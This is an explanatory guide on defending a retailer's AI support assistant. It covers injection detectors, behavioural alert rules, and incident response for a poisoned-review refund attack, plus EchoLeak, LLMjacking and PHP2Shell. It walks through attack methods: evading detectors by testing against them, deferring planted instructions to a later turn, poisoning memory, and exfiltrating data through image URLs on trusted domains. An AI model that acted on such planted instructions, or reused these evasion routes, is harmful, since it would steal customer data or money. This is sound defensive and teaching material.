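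Attackers can probably get past a detector by practising on it. If a company uses a free detector, an attacker can download it and privately test versions of a message, so the company would see only the version that passes. A hosted or privately trained detector is harder to practise on, although an attacker can still learn from the AI assistant's replies. The company therefore shouldn't tell a sender that a detector caught their message or what score it received.

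An attacker's skill affects the false-positive rate much less than the detection rate, because false positives depend on what honest customers write. The retailer can therefore measure its false-positive rate fairly reliably in advance, but should treat any detection rate as a best case.

### Reasons to use a detector anyway

A detector can stop some attackers even if a determined one can beat it. Many injections on the web are not aimed at any particular company, and their writers won't revise them to get past one company's detector. A more serious attacker needs wording that both evades the detector and makes the model act, which takes more attempts. Each failed attempt may leave an alert in the logs.

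Those alerts are useful even at 7% precision, because a flagged item is 70 times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random. Once investigators confirm one attack, they can search for the same wording elsewhere or for other messages from the same account, which can reveal attacks the detector missed.

If the retailer blocked every flagged item, it would ignore about 13,300 harmless messages, reviews and notes a month, and some customers would never get an answer. It could instead let the assistant read the flagged text but remove its access to the refund tool for the rest of that conversation. The assistant could still say when a kettle will arrive, and an employee would handle any refund.

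Withholding the tool creates little extra work. Suppose the assistant pays 100 refunds a day and reads five outside texts per conversation. With a false-positive rate of 1.33% per text, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 1 − 0.9867^5, or about 6.5%. Employees would handle six or seven extra refunds a day, and those customers would wait a little longer. That is reasonable for a benefit that depends on the attacker's skill. Withholding the tool doesn't prevent attacks like the one on Bunq's assistant, where the answer itself did the harm, so the retailer might also remove links from replies in flagged conversations.

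A detector doesn't justify loosening the limits on refunds, which hold even when it misses an attack.

### Setting a threshold on the retailer's own traffic

A threshold from a vendor or a published test reflects somebody else's text. Cloudflare advises customers to start by only logging what the detector flags, review those prompts, adjust the threshold, and turn on blocking once they are confident. The retailer can do this more systematically:

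1. It runs the detector for a few weeks without acting on the scores, giving it each text in exactly the format the assistant will see.
2. It draws a random sample of 20,000 items and has employees read only those that score above a low threshold, such as 0.3. They label each one as harmless or malicious.
3. It plants 300 test attacks in copies of real reviews, emails and delivery notes, and counts how many exceed each possible threshold.
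4. It chooses a threshold for each response, then checks the false-positive rate on a fresh sample.

Employees can estimate the false-positive rate by reading only the flagged items in the sample, because unflagged items can't be false alarms. Only about 20 of the 20,000 items are likely to be malicious, so treating all the unread ones as harmless hardly changes the estimate. The following example figures are invented, and the monthly columns assume the retailer's usual million items and 1,000 attacks.

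| Threshold | Harmless items flagged, of about 20,000 | Test attacks caught, of 300 | False alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 400 (2%) | 270 (90%) | 20,000 | 4% |
| 0.70 | 100 (0.5%) | 225 (75%) | 5,000 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 10 (0.05%) | 135 (45%) | 500 | 47% |

The retailer could use two thresholds. It could withhold the refund tool above 0.70, where a false alarm makes a customer wait briefly, and alert a security employee only above 0.95, where about half the alerts would be real. The second threshold depends mostly on how many alerts its staff have time to read.

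The estimate for 0.95 is based on only ten false alarms, so the true monthly number could be anywhere from about 250 to 900. A larger sample would narrow this range. Step 4 needs a fresh sample because a threshold chosen to perform well on one dataset usually performs slightly worse on the next.

Thresholds don't carry over to new versions of a detector either. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The format of the text can also affect how often a detector raises false alarms. In Liu's tests, removing the field names from AgentDojo's tool results cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20% to 6.7%. The retailer should therefore repeat the measurement whenever it updates the detector or an engineer changes how order records appear in the prompt.

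## Detecting attacks from system behaviour

An attacker can reword a malicious review until it passes a text detector, but gains nothing unless the system then does something, such as pay a refund, send data to an outside address or run up a bill. Behavioural detection looks for these actions in the logs, whatever wording caused them.

Monitoring a system's actions also means checking far fewer items than monitoring the text it receives. The retailer's assistant reads a million outside texts a month but pays only about 3,000 refunds. A rule that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items would raise about 10,000 false alarms a month on the texts and 30 on the refunds. But an action often appears in the log only after it has happened, so behavioural rules tend to shorten attacks rather than prevent them.

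### From a catalogue of attacks to a rule

A security team that writes rules only for the attacks it knows will miss others. MITRE ATLAS (2026) is a free public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages, such as stealing credentials or getting data out. It also includes mitigations and case studies of real incidents and researchers' tests.

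Each technique in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue has a maturity rating. "Feasible" techniques have worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Demonstrated" techniques have worked in tests on realistic systems, and "Realized" ones have appeared in real attacks. A small team can filter techniques by rating on the catalogue's website and begin with those that criminals already use. The catalogue also changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one project and a switch to monthly releases.

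ATLAS describes attacks but doesn't supply ready-made detection rules. MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, ATT&CK, goes further. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2025) introduced detection strategies and analytics for its techniques, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) added techniques that involve AI. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that links attacks to the parts of a system they affect. But MITRE D3FEND's *Cost Harvesting*, on attacks that run up a victim's AI bill, has no such links yet, and neither does MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*. The retailer's team therefore has to write most of its own rules, which it could do as follows:

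1. **Choose a technique.** The team picks "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", rated Realized, in which an attacker gets an agent to send data out with its own tools.
2. **Name the traces.** The assistant reads text written by an outsider, then emails customer data to an unfamiliar address.
3. **Find the log fields.** The team needs the retrieved documents, the tool's name and arguments, and the addresses on the customer's account.
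4. **Write the condition.** The rule applies if a conversation includes outside text and the assistant then sends an email to an address that has not been on the account for at least seven days.
5. **Test it on past data.** The team runs the rule on 90 days of logs and reads the alerts.
6. **Assign a response.** The email tool holds the message until an employee has checked it.

Suppose the test in step 5 produces 1,350 alerts, or 15 a day, nearly all from honest customers who wanted a receipt sent to a work address. The team could reduce these alerts by exempting only receipts that ordinary code fills in from a fixed template, because the model can't add anything to them. If this leaves 180 alerts, an employee has two a day to check. Exempting any address that the customer typed into the chat would be riskier, because it would have missed the Instagram thefts, in which attackers typed in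 their own addresses.

Past data probably contains few attacks, so it mainly shows how often the rule interrupts normal work. To find out whether the rule catches attacks, testers have to attack a copy of the assistant.

The rule covers the whole conversation because an attacker can delay the harmful action. In one MITRE ATLAS case study, Google's Gemini could not use sensitive tools in the same turn in which it read untrusted text. A researcher got around this by planting instructions that took effect in the next turn. A rule that covers the whole conversation is still too narrow if the assistant keeps memories between conversations. In another case study, a researcher used a shared document to plant false memories in ChatGPT, and these persisted in later chats.

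### Rules for five attacks

The table gives a possible rule for each of five attacks, with ATLAS's maturity rating in brackets. The numbers in the rules are invented, and a company would set its own from its logs.

| Attack | Signal | Data source | Rule | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model credential (Realized) | Somebody uses the key from an unfamiliar place | Cloud audit log or the provider's usage records | Alert on any call from outside the retailer's own servers | Engineers move the assistant to new servers |
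| Data sent to a new destination (Realized) | The assistant reads outside text, then sends data somewhere new | Retrieved documents, tool arguments and network log | Hold any message to a destination that is new for this customer | A customer wants order details sent to a work address |
| Altered documents (Demonstrated) or training data (Realized) | A document changes without approval, or suddenly appears in many unrelated conversations | Hashes, the data store's change log and the retrieval log | Alert if a policy page differs from its approved version, or if a document's share of conversations rises tenfold in a day | An employee skips the approval step, or a product recall makes one notice relevant to everyone |
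| Bulk querying to copy a model (Realized) | One person or group asks far more questions than a customer would | Gateway log, grouped by account, payment card and device | Alert above 300 requests a day from one account, or 1,000 from linked accounts | A business customer checks hundreds of orders |
| Runaway spending (Feasible) | Spending stays above its usual level | Token counts and the provider's bill | Alert when accumulated excess spending passes $300 | A sale brings in more customers |

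The credential rule should be the most reliable. Only the retailer's servers need the key, so a call from anywhere else is suspicious even if it costs only a cent. If the provider can restrict a key to particular network addresses, the retailer should use that setting to block these calls altogether.

Bulk querying is harder to detect because the attacker can spread the queries across many accounts. Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 answers to train a useful copy of the model. One account making 300 requests a day would need 11 months, but 100 accounts at that rate would need less than four days. MITRE ATLAS therefore advises companies that limit requests to watch for attackers who rotate accounts or use stolen credentials. Shared payment cards, devices and sign-up times can link the accounts. A retailer that only rents its model can give this rule a low priority, because a copy would mostly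 harm the model's developer.

### Watching documents and training data

The retailer's search index needs different rules for policy pages, which change rarely and only with an employee's approval, and for reviews, which strangers add all day.

The retailer can store a hash of each approved policy page and compare it with the hash of the live page every hour. A different hash without a recorded approval means that somebody has bypassed the procedure. The hashes belong in a separate account, like the logs. The retailer should also check the copy inside the search index, because the assistant reads that copy and an attacker could change it without touching the original page.

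Hashes are little help with reviews, which may be malicious from the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for a document that dominates the search results of unrelated users. A kettle review should appear in conversations about kettles. If it also appears when customers ask about sofas and gift cards, its author may have written it to match as many questions as possible. This rule misses a narrower attack that ATLAS describes, in which the planted text appears for only one question. For high-stakes questions, such as how to get a refund, the retailer could avoid the problem by letting the assistant search only the policy pages.

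Poisoned training data can show up as an unusual burst of similar contributions. In an incident in the ATLAS catalogue, McAfee researchers noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many variants to VirusTotal, a site for sharing suspicious files, within a short time. Their code was 74–98% similar, and they all had the same creation time. Several security vendors had begun to classify the files as ransomware, even though most of the files wouldn't run.

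Before training a model on chat transcripts, the retailer could look for the same pattern by counting near-duplicates and contributions from new accounts. An attacker who spreads 250 different messages over a year would probably escape notice, so these checks can't replace the cap on how much any one account contributes.

### Detecting a slow thief

Suppose the retailer spends an average of $400 a day on its model, with a standard deviation of $60, a measure of how much daily spending varies. An engineer sets an alarm at $640, four standard deviations above the average, so busy days almost never trigger it. A thief then steals the key and uses $150 of model time a day.

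Spending now averages $550, still well below the alarm threshold. If daily spending is normally distributed, the alarm has about a 7% chance of going off each day, so the theft would continue for about 15 days on average.

A running total can catch the thief sooner by adding up the daily excesses. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each day a program calculates

S = max(0, previous S + spending − 430)

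and raises an alarm if S is above 300. The 430 is the average plus an allowance of $30, so S usually falls back towards zero on ordinary days. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a quiet month from building up a negative total that would hide a later theft.

If S starts at zero and normal spending stays at its average, the thief adds 550 − 430 = 120 to S each day. S reaches 120, 240 and then 360, so the alarm goes off on the third day, after the thief has taken $450.

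Part of this improvement comes from the running total's more sensitive setting. It would raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years, while the $640 alarm would almost never raise one. A simple alarm at $584 would have about the same false-alarm rate as the running total and would catch this thief nearly as fast, in three or four days on average. The running total has a much larger advantage against smaller thefts. It would catch a thief who takes $60 a day after about ten days, compared with 52 days for the $584 alarm.

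Legitimate growth also sets off the alarm on the running total. If a new product line raises average spending by 10%, to $440, the alarm will go off after about three weeks. It is better to divide spending by the number of customer conversations than to keep recalculating the average, which would rise along with the theft if a thief started small and took a little more each week. New customers raise both spending and the number of conversations, while a thief with the key raises only spending.

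The retailer can avoid averages by comparing the provider's bill with its gateway's records. If the bill is $550 and the recorded requests account for only $400, somebody is using the key elsewhere, however busy the day was. This comparison misses waste that passes through the gateway, such as an agent stuck in a loop or a stranger using the support chat as a free chatbot. The retailer therefore still needs the running total and a limit on the tool calls and tokens that one conversation can use.

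### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

The attack began when an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's detector for such instructions failed to stop the email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search step fetched the email along with internal documents. Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained some of the internal data. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee having to click on anything.

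An attack like this would leave several traces:

- Copilot retrieved an email from an outside sender while answering a question about internal matters.
- The answer contained the address of an outside image, with an unusually long string of characters in it.
- The employee's browser requested that address as soon as the answer appeared.

The outside email is weak evidence of an attack, because employees receive such emails all day. The image address is much stronger evidence, since an assistant that answers questions about company files rarely needs pictures from other websites. The browser's request would also be a good signal, but a rule that flags new destinations could have missed it. Aim's researchers sent the request through one of Microsoft's own web addresses, which the browser was set to trust and which passed the data on. The request also came from the employee's computer, so a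 log that covered only the AI system's servers would not include it.

Aim's researchers found EchoLeak by looking for flaws, not from an alert. The case therefore shows which signals a detection rule could use, but not whether any company's monitoring would have caught a real attacker.

Other attacks have also used trusted addresses. MITRE ATLAS describes a 2023 test in which a researcher leaked conversations from Google's Bard assistant through a script on a Google-owned domain. It also describes SesameOp, malware that received its commands through OpenAI's API. Microsoft's investigators found it on a system that intruders had been in for several months. At a company that already used OpenAI's models, the destination would have looked normal, but the program making the connection and the key it used would not have.

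A destination rule should therefore approve exact addresses for particular programs, not every address that belongs to Microsoft, Google or OpenAI. The retailer can also remove this route altogether by having its chat window display images only from its own product catalogue.

### Stolen credentials that ran up model bills

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that criminals had used stolen cloud credentials to run language models on other companies' accounts, a practice it called "LLMjacking". According to MITRE ATLAS, the thieves set up a server that could give other criminals access to the models while the victims paid. Their tools worked with about ten AI services, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

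Sysdig estimated that in the worst case, a victim could lose $46,000 a day from the misuse of a single model. The retailer therefore needs more than a daily check, because a thief could cause that loss before the running total is updated. An hourly check would reduce the worst loss to about $1,900, if the provider reports usage that quickly.

The thieves left traces before they ran up large charges. According to Sysdig's report, they sent requests designed to fail, because the error messages revealed which models the account could use. They also checked whether the account kept a record of prompts. The cloud provider's audit log recorded both steps, along with the credential and network address used. A support assistant does not need to check its own logging settings, so an alert for that check would almost never be a false alarm. It could also give the retailer time to cancel the key before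 the expensive calls begin.

Sysdig's researchers noticed the thefts by studying this activity. The published accounts don't attribute the discovery to a victim's billing alarm. The signals were all in ordinary logs, which suggests that many victims could have detected the theft by checking them. The thieves' interest in logging also supports ATLAS's view that keeping records can discourage attackers who want to stay hidden.

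With a hard spending limit of $1,000 a day, the retailer could lose at most $1,000 a day to a thief, even if nobody saw an alert. However, the thief could use up the budget early in the morning and leave customers without an assistant. If each application's key has its own limit, a theft from one application won't stop the others.

### What the cloud providers' alerts cover

Large cloud providers sell monitoring services with ready-made alerts for AI systems. According to documentation published by late 2025, these services differed considerably in what they covered, and the providers often add new alerts.

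Microsoft's Defender for Cloud had the broadest list of alerts, for the models that Microsoft hosts. They covered attempts to break a model's safety rules, credentials or sensitive data in answers, phishing links, and access from suspicious network addresses. They also covered "wallet attacks", meaning unusual volumes of requests that could run up a bill.

Amazon's GuardDuty concentrated on the cloud account. It could alert a customer when somebody unexpectedly removed a model's safety filters or changed the source of its training data, or used a server's stolen credentials from elsewhere. Google's Security Command Center also focused on identities. For example, it looked for a long-unused account that started using AI services, and for AI activity from a new country.

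These services work best for the credential rule, because a provider sees the network addresses and login patterns of many customers and can recognise a known attacker. They are much weaker on attacks that abuse the retailer's own business rules. Amazon cannot know that a $49.50 refund went to the wrong customer unless the retailer tells it who should have received the money. A provider's alerts also generally cover only what runs in its own cloud, so a retailer that hosts its application with Amazon but rents its model directly from OpenAI may get no alerts about the model calls.

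The providers' documentation explains what each alert means, but not what share of attacks it catches or how often it is wrong. No published independent test seems to compare the three services on AI attacks, so the retailer can run a small test of its own. An employee can use a spare key from another country, send a burst of requests and change a safety setting on a test model, then record which alerts arrive and how long they take. The retailer should repeat the test every few months, since a change in settings can stop an alert from working without anyone noticing.

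### When an agent has no stable normal behaviour

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that operators use rules or *behavioural baselines* (records of what a system normally does) to trigger alerts or pause an agent. But they acknowledge that agents' dynamic behaviour makes it hard to keep track of what an agent should be doing.

A traditional payment program performs the same steps every time, but an AI agent may answer one question about a late delivery with a single order lookup and the next with three lookups and a search of the returns policy. If the security team treats every new sequence of steps as suspicious, it will get false alarms all day. Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. If the team tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, the daily chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, which means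 false alarms on five or six days a month.

The retailer can reduce the variation by choosing what to measure. The order of the steps varies a lot, but the number of refunds per 1,000 conversations probably doesn't. It can also compare each Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings instead of with the average hour. This won't help with rare events such as a product recall, so the person who reads the alerts needs to know what the rest of the company is doing.

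A baseline can become outdated as soon as engineers install a new model or rewrite the system prompt. Before launch, the team can run the new version on a copy of recent traffic, with dummy tools, and build a provisional baseline from the results. This is better than turning the alarms off for a few weeks to collect new data, because an attacker could do a lot of damage in that time. The team can keep the old limits on money and data in force throughout, since a new model does not justify larger refunds.

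An attack that is already under way when the team collects its baseline data becomes part of the baseline. The attacks on Meta's assistant lasted more than six weeks, so a baseline built during May 2026 would have included password resets to strangers' addresses as normal behaviour. The team should read a sample of the actions in the data before relying on it, starting with the ones that would do the most harm.

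The most serious objection to detecting attacks from system behaviour is that a careful attacker can stay within the normal range. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools tuned to normal behaviour may not detect an impostor using an agent's credentials until a clear anomaly appears. If an AI assistant normally pays 100 refunds a day, three fraudulent ones won't stand out in the total.

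Rules about things that should never happen don't have this weakness, because one violation is enough for an alert, no matter how much the agent's behaviour varies. For example, the payment system should never pay a refund that the refund service didn't record, and nobody should use the assistant's key from outside the retailer's servers. Some harmful actions, such as a refund on an order the customer wanted to keep, break no fixed rule. For those, the retailer has to rely on baselines, customer complaints and the daily limits on losses.

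Baselines also work better for agents that can do less. A support assistant with four tools has a fairly narrow range of normal behaviour, so a new kind of action stands out. A general office agent that can write programs, browse the web and email anyone might do something new every hour for legitimate reasons. Removing a tool that an agent rarely needs therefore makes attacks easier to detect as well as less harmful.

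## Responding to an AI security incident

In the earlier example of the 60 kettle refunds, 57 followed from one planted review. The refunds began on the afternoon of Thursday 12 November 2026, and a finance employee notices them at 9:10 a.m. the next day. Each was for $49.50 and passed every check in the refund service. The assistant has approved about $2,800 in improper refunds, and the attack is still going on.

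ETSI's standard requires the retailer to have a tested plan for responding to an AI security incident. The table shows one possible plan, with invented target times measured from the alert.

| Step | Owner | Target | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Security employee on call | 10 minutes | A sample of refunds proves improper |
| Withdraw the refund tool | Engineer on call | 15 minutes | The refund service rejects a test request |
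| Revoke credentials | Team that manages accounts and keys | 30 minutes | The old keys and tokens no longer work |
| Preserve evidence | Lead investigator | 1 hour | Prompts, model version, settings, documents and logs are in separate storage |
| Find every session that read the review | Log analyst | 4 hours | A search finds no further sessions or copies |
| Quarantine documents and memory | Owner of the search index | 8 hours | The assistant can't retrieve any of them |
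| Restore a known good state | Engineering lead | 24 hours | The restored data matches an approved copy |
| Retest | Testers who didn't build the fix | 3 days | The assistant passes a test set in advance |
| Notify | Privacy lawyer | First decision within 24 hours | Regulators, customers and partners have the notices they are due |

The lawyer starts work in the first hour, because some legal deadlines expire before the retest ends.

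### The first hour

The security employee opens five of the refunds and finds that none of the customers had asked for money back. If the evidence were still unclear after ten minutes, the engineer should withdraw the tool anyway. The assistant normally pays 100 refunds a day, so a false alarm that lasted an hour would delay refunds to about four customers.

The engineer turns refunds off in the refund service. Adding "do not issue refunds" to the system prompt would be weaker, because a hijacked model could still issue them. If the retailer holds each refund for four hours before paying, staff can also cancel the last 12 or so refunds.

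The malicious instruction could still spread if the assistant keeps saving text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of attacks that stay dormant until triggered, recommends making shared storage read-only and blocking outgoing connections at the start. These measures help even when nobody knows where the malicious text is. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, also recommends freezing queues. At the retailer, these would hold emails the assistant hasn't answered yet.

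Nobody seems to have stolen a key, but investigators can't rule it out this early. The team revokes the assistant's credentials and starts a reduced version under a new identity that has no permission to issue refunds.

Investigators should copy the evidence before anyone starts repairs. An employee who deletes the review before it is copied may destroy the only record of its wording. The copies should include the system prompt, tool descriptions, search index and stored memories as well as the logs.

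The model provider may have some of the evidence, such as which model answered and whether a filter was triggered. Within the hour, the retailer should send the provider the identifiers of the 60 requests and ask it to preserve its records. Otherwise, a provider that deletes prompts after 30 days may delete them during the investigation. A provider that stores nothing won't be able to supply this evidence.

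*AIR* (2026) proposes building some of this response into the agent. After each step, the system checks whether the agent's last action caused an incident. If it did, the agent follows prescribed instructions to contain and repair the harm, ends the task and helps write a rule against similar plans. This could stop an attack in seconds rather than 19 hours. But the model making the repair may still be following the attacker's text, so the retailer would also need a switch in the refund service.

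### When the failure does not repeat

The log analyst finds that 380 conversations retrieved the review and 57 of them (15%) led to an improper refund. An engineer who replays one of these conversations may therefore see nothing wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that an agent can act differently on identical prompts because of randomness in the model or changes in its surroundings.

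If each replay independently has a 15% chance of triggering a refund, ten replays will all look normal about 20% of the time (0.85^10). The engineer needs 19 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refund. A few clean replays are no reason to close the case, because the payment records prove that the refunds happened.

An AI security incident may have no single faulty part, whereas engineers can often fix an ordinary incident by finding and patching the faulty code. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the cause may be a combination of text, model behaviour, retrieved documents and tools, and that the fix may be a change to any of them. The retailer can't patch the model's tendency to follow instructions in reviews, but it can change the application so that a conversation loses access to the refund tool once it retrieves text written by another customer. This would also stop attacks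 with different wording.

### Removing the instruction from memory

Suppose the assistant writes a short note after each chat to help with the customer's next one. The notes from 22 of the 380 conversations now include the claim that kettle buyers are entitled to a goodwill refund. The marketing team's program has also copied the claim into a summary of the kettle's reviews, and the assistant's search index includes that summary. Deleting the original review would leave the notes, the summary and the index entry in place.

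*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can reappear from summaries, indexes and copies after an apparent cleanup. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking a harmful action, repairing the item that caused it and repairing everything derived from that item. By 9:25 the retailer has blocked the harmful action but has not yet repaired anything.

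The analyst can trace the rest in rounds. The first search finds every session that read the review, and the second finds every note or summary that those sessions or other programs produced from it. The third finds sessions that read those notes and summaries, and the searches continue this way until a round finds nothing new. Quarantined items go where investigators can retrieve them but the assistant can't.

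Removing only the malicious memories from an AI agent is difficult. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested memory attacks on 24 combinations of agents, models and memory systems, and 50.3% of the attacks succeeded in both storing a malicious memory and causing the harmful action. After successful poisonings, repair removed the malicious memory and kept the harmless ones only 56.1% of the time. Repairs failed more often because they damaged harmless memories than because they left the malicious one in place.

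*memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven recovery methods on a memory store with 30 malicious entries. It scores each method as

recovery = harmonic mean(share of bad entries removed, share of usefulness kept) × resistance to the bad entries returning

In *memorywire*'s test of ways to remove bad entries from an AI system's memory, deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036. A method that removes 90% of the bad entries, keeps 60% of the memory's usefulness and lets nothing return scores 0.72. Doing nothing or wiping the whole store scores zero. The test was small, and the result favours *memorywire*'s own proposal, a format that records the source of each memory. But a detector trained to find attacks would plausibly miss a false statement about refund policy, because it looks normal.

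Every automatic method that left the rest of the memory store intact failed when malicious instructions were embedded in otherwise legitimate memories. For example, a note might correctly say that a customer wants parcels left with a neighbour and then add the false refund policy. The retailer should therefore quarantine the notes from all 380 conversations, not just the 22 that look suspicious, and have employees restore the useful parts. At a minute per conversation, the review would take a little over six hours.

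### Rolling back, switching models or reducing the service

When the harm came through one tool, the best first choice is usually to turn off that tool and keep the rest of the service running. For example, the assistant can still answer questions about deliveries while employees handle refunds. If the answers themselves are harmful, as in the phishing attack on Bunq's assistant, the retailer should replace them with fixed text or send customers to employees.

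Rolling back is most useful when the trouble began with a change, such as a new system prompt or model version. Here the trouble began with a review, so restoring last week's prompt would not fix it. The retailer should restore the search index and memory to their state before the review appeared, then add back newer material that staff have checked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* advises keeping backup accounts out of agents' reach and at least one copy offline or under separate administration, in case an attack targets the backups too.

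Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause it to repeat actions. If the assistant returns to Thursday noon and finds Thursday's emails unanswered, it may request the same refunds again. The refund service can prevent this by keeping its own permanent record of the orders it has refunded, which the retailer should leave unchanged when it restores the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent state offered a way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review from November, still lists cleaning up poisoned memory and reconstructing events among the directions for research. The retailer therefore can't assume that a vendor's "restore" button works without testing it.

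Switching models makes sense if the current one seems to have a backdoor, if the provider has suffered a serious breach, or if replays show that another model resists the attack much better. For example, if the review triggers a refund in 15 of 100 replays on the current model and none on another, switching would probably help against this attack. It wouldn't remove the poisoned notes, and the new model may be more vulnerable to other wording. The retailer should switch only to a model it has already tested with its own prompts and tools.

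Before the retailer turns refunds back on, testers replay the attack on a test copy of the repaired assistant with the quarantined text restored. If none of 300 replays causes a refund, the attack's success rate is probably below 1%. The testers should also try new attacks and add this one to the tests for future versions. The retailer can then restore refunds in stages, starting with 5% of conversations and a $10 cap.

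### Reporting duties and deadlines

Most reporting duties depend on what happened to data or services. The table lists the main ones for companies in the EU and the United States.

| Law | Whom it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations responsible for personal data within its scope | Regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high |
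| US state breach laws | Companies that hold specified kinds of personal data | Varies: 30 days in some states, 45 or 60 in others, or "without unreasonable delay" |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material |
| US Safeguards Rule | Non-bank financial companies, including retailers that issue their own credit cards | 30 days after discovery, if it involves unencrypted data on at least 500 consumers |
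| US bank incident rule | Banks | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial companies | Four hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware; fuller reports follow |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including online marketplaces | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours and final report a month later |

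Once the government's final rule takes effect, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will require the organisations it covers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

The kettle refunds alone probably trigger few of these duties. A loss of $2,800 is not material for a large listed company, and a retailer that sells only its own goods is not an online marketplace. But if investigators discover at 1 p.m. on Friday that the assistant also revealed some customers' addresses to strangers, the retailer must tell the data protection regulator by about 1 p.m. on Monday, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours include the weekend. The retailer can send an incomplete notice and add details later. Even if it doesn't notify the regulator, it must keep a record of the breach.

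In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour notice deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches, so the lawyer should check the current rule. Contracts can add other deadlines. For example, card companies usually expect immediate notice if card data may have leaked.

Other laws cover only companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for large frontier developers from 1 January 2027. Renting such a model doesn't make a retailer a frontier developer, however high its revenue. The provider may have to report an incident when the retailer does not, but far more often only the retailer has to report.

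### Sharing information through CISA

The retailer can also warn others voluntarily. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 to explain how companies can share information about AI incidents with the government and each other. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises, held with companies and foreign partners, that were meant to provide lessons for the playbook.

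A useful report would include the wording of the review, the model version, how the retailer noticed the attack and what stopped it. It should leave out customers' names. Other retailers could then search their own reviews for the same text. The retailer should also tell its model provider, which may see the same attack against its other customers.

Sending a report to CISA doesn't satisfy the duties in the table. The main legal protection for companies that share such information comes from a 2015 law that lapsed in October 2025 before Congress temporarily extended it. The retailer's lawyer should therefore confirm, before an incident occurs, that the law still applies.

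### The PHP emergency of October 2026

An attacker who can run code on the retailer's web server could steal the assistant's keys, rewrite policy pages or impersonate customers, all without planting a review. Many online shops run on PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

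The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one flaw that occurred when a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP could then leave half-prepared data in memory and later treat it as valid. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) reports that researchers had found related bugs in 2024, but these seemed impossible to exploit and stayed unfixed.

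Companies can no longer safely postpone fixing a flaw just because it looks too hard to exploit. Pearlman (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell* that the security company Calif produced a working attack in August 2026 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, an engineer who had worked on the 2024 audit writes that three teams independently turned the old defect into an attack within six weeks. Tolmo has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells automated security testing, but its engineer had himself reported problems in the same code.

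Pearlman reports that the repair took about ten weeks and changed around 200 files. The flaws became public just before the planned release, when their reference numbers appeared on forums and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes were released. A retailer that installed updates once a month could have been exposed for weeks.

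Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That doesn't establish whether the later attackers used AI. Alspach (2026) notes in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that early reports didn't identify the attackers or establish how many organisations they had compromised. In Whittaker's account, defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. The low damage might mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the quick reaction worked.

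InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed. With an up-to-date inventory, they would have known within minutes whether they ran PHP. The retailer could aim to install emergency fixes on public servers within 24 hours and restrict access to any server that must wait. Because attacks began before the fixes, it should also search the logs of exposed servers for earlier intrusions and replace the keys if it finds signs of one.

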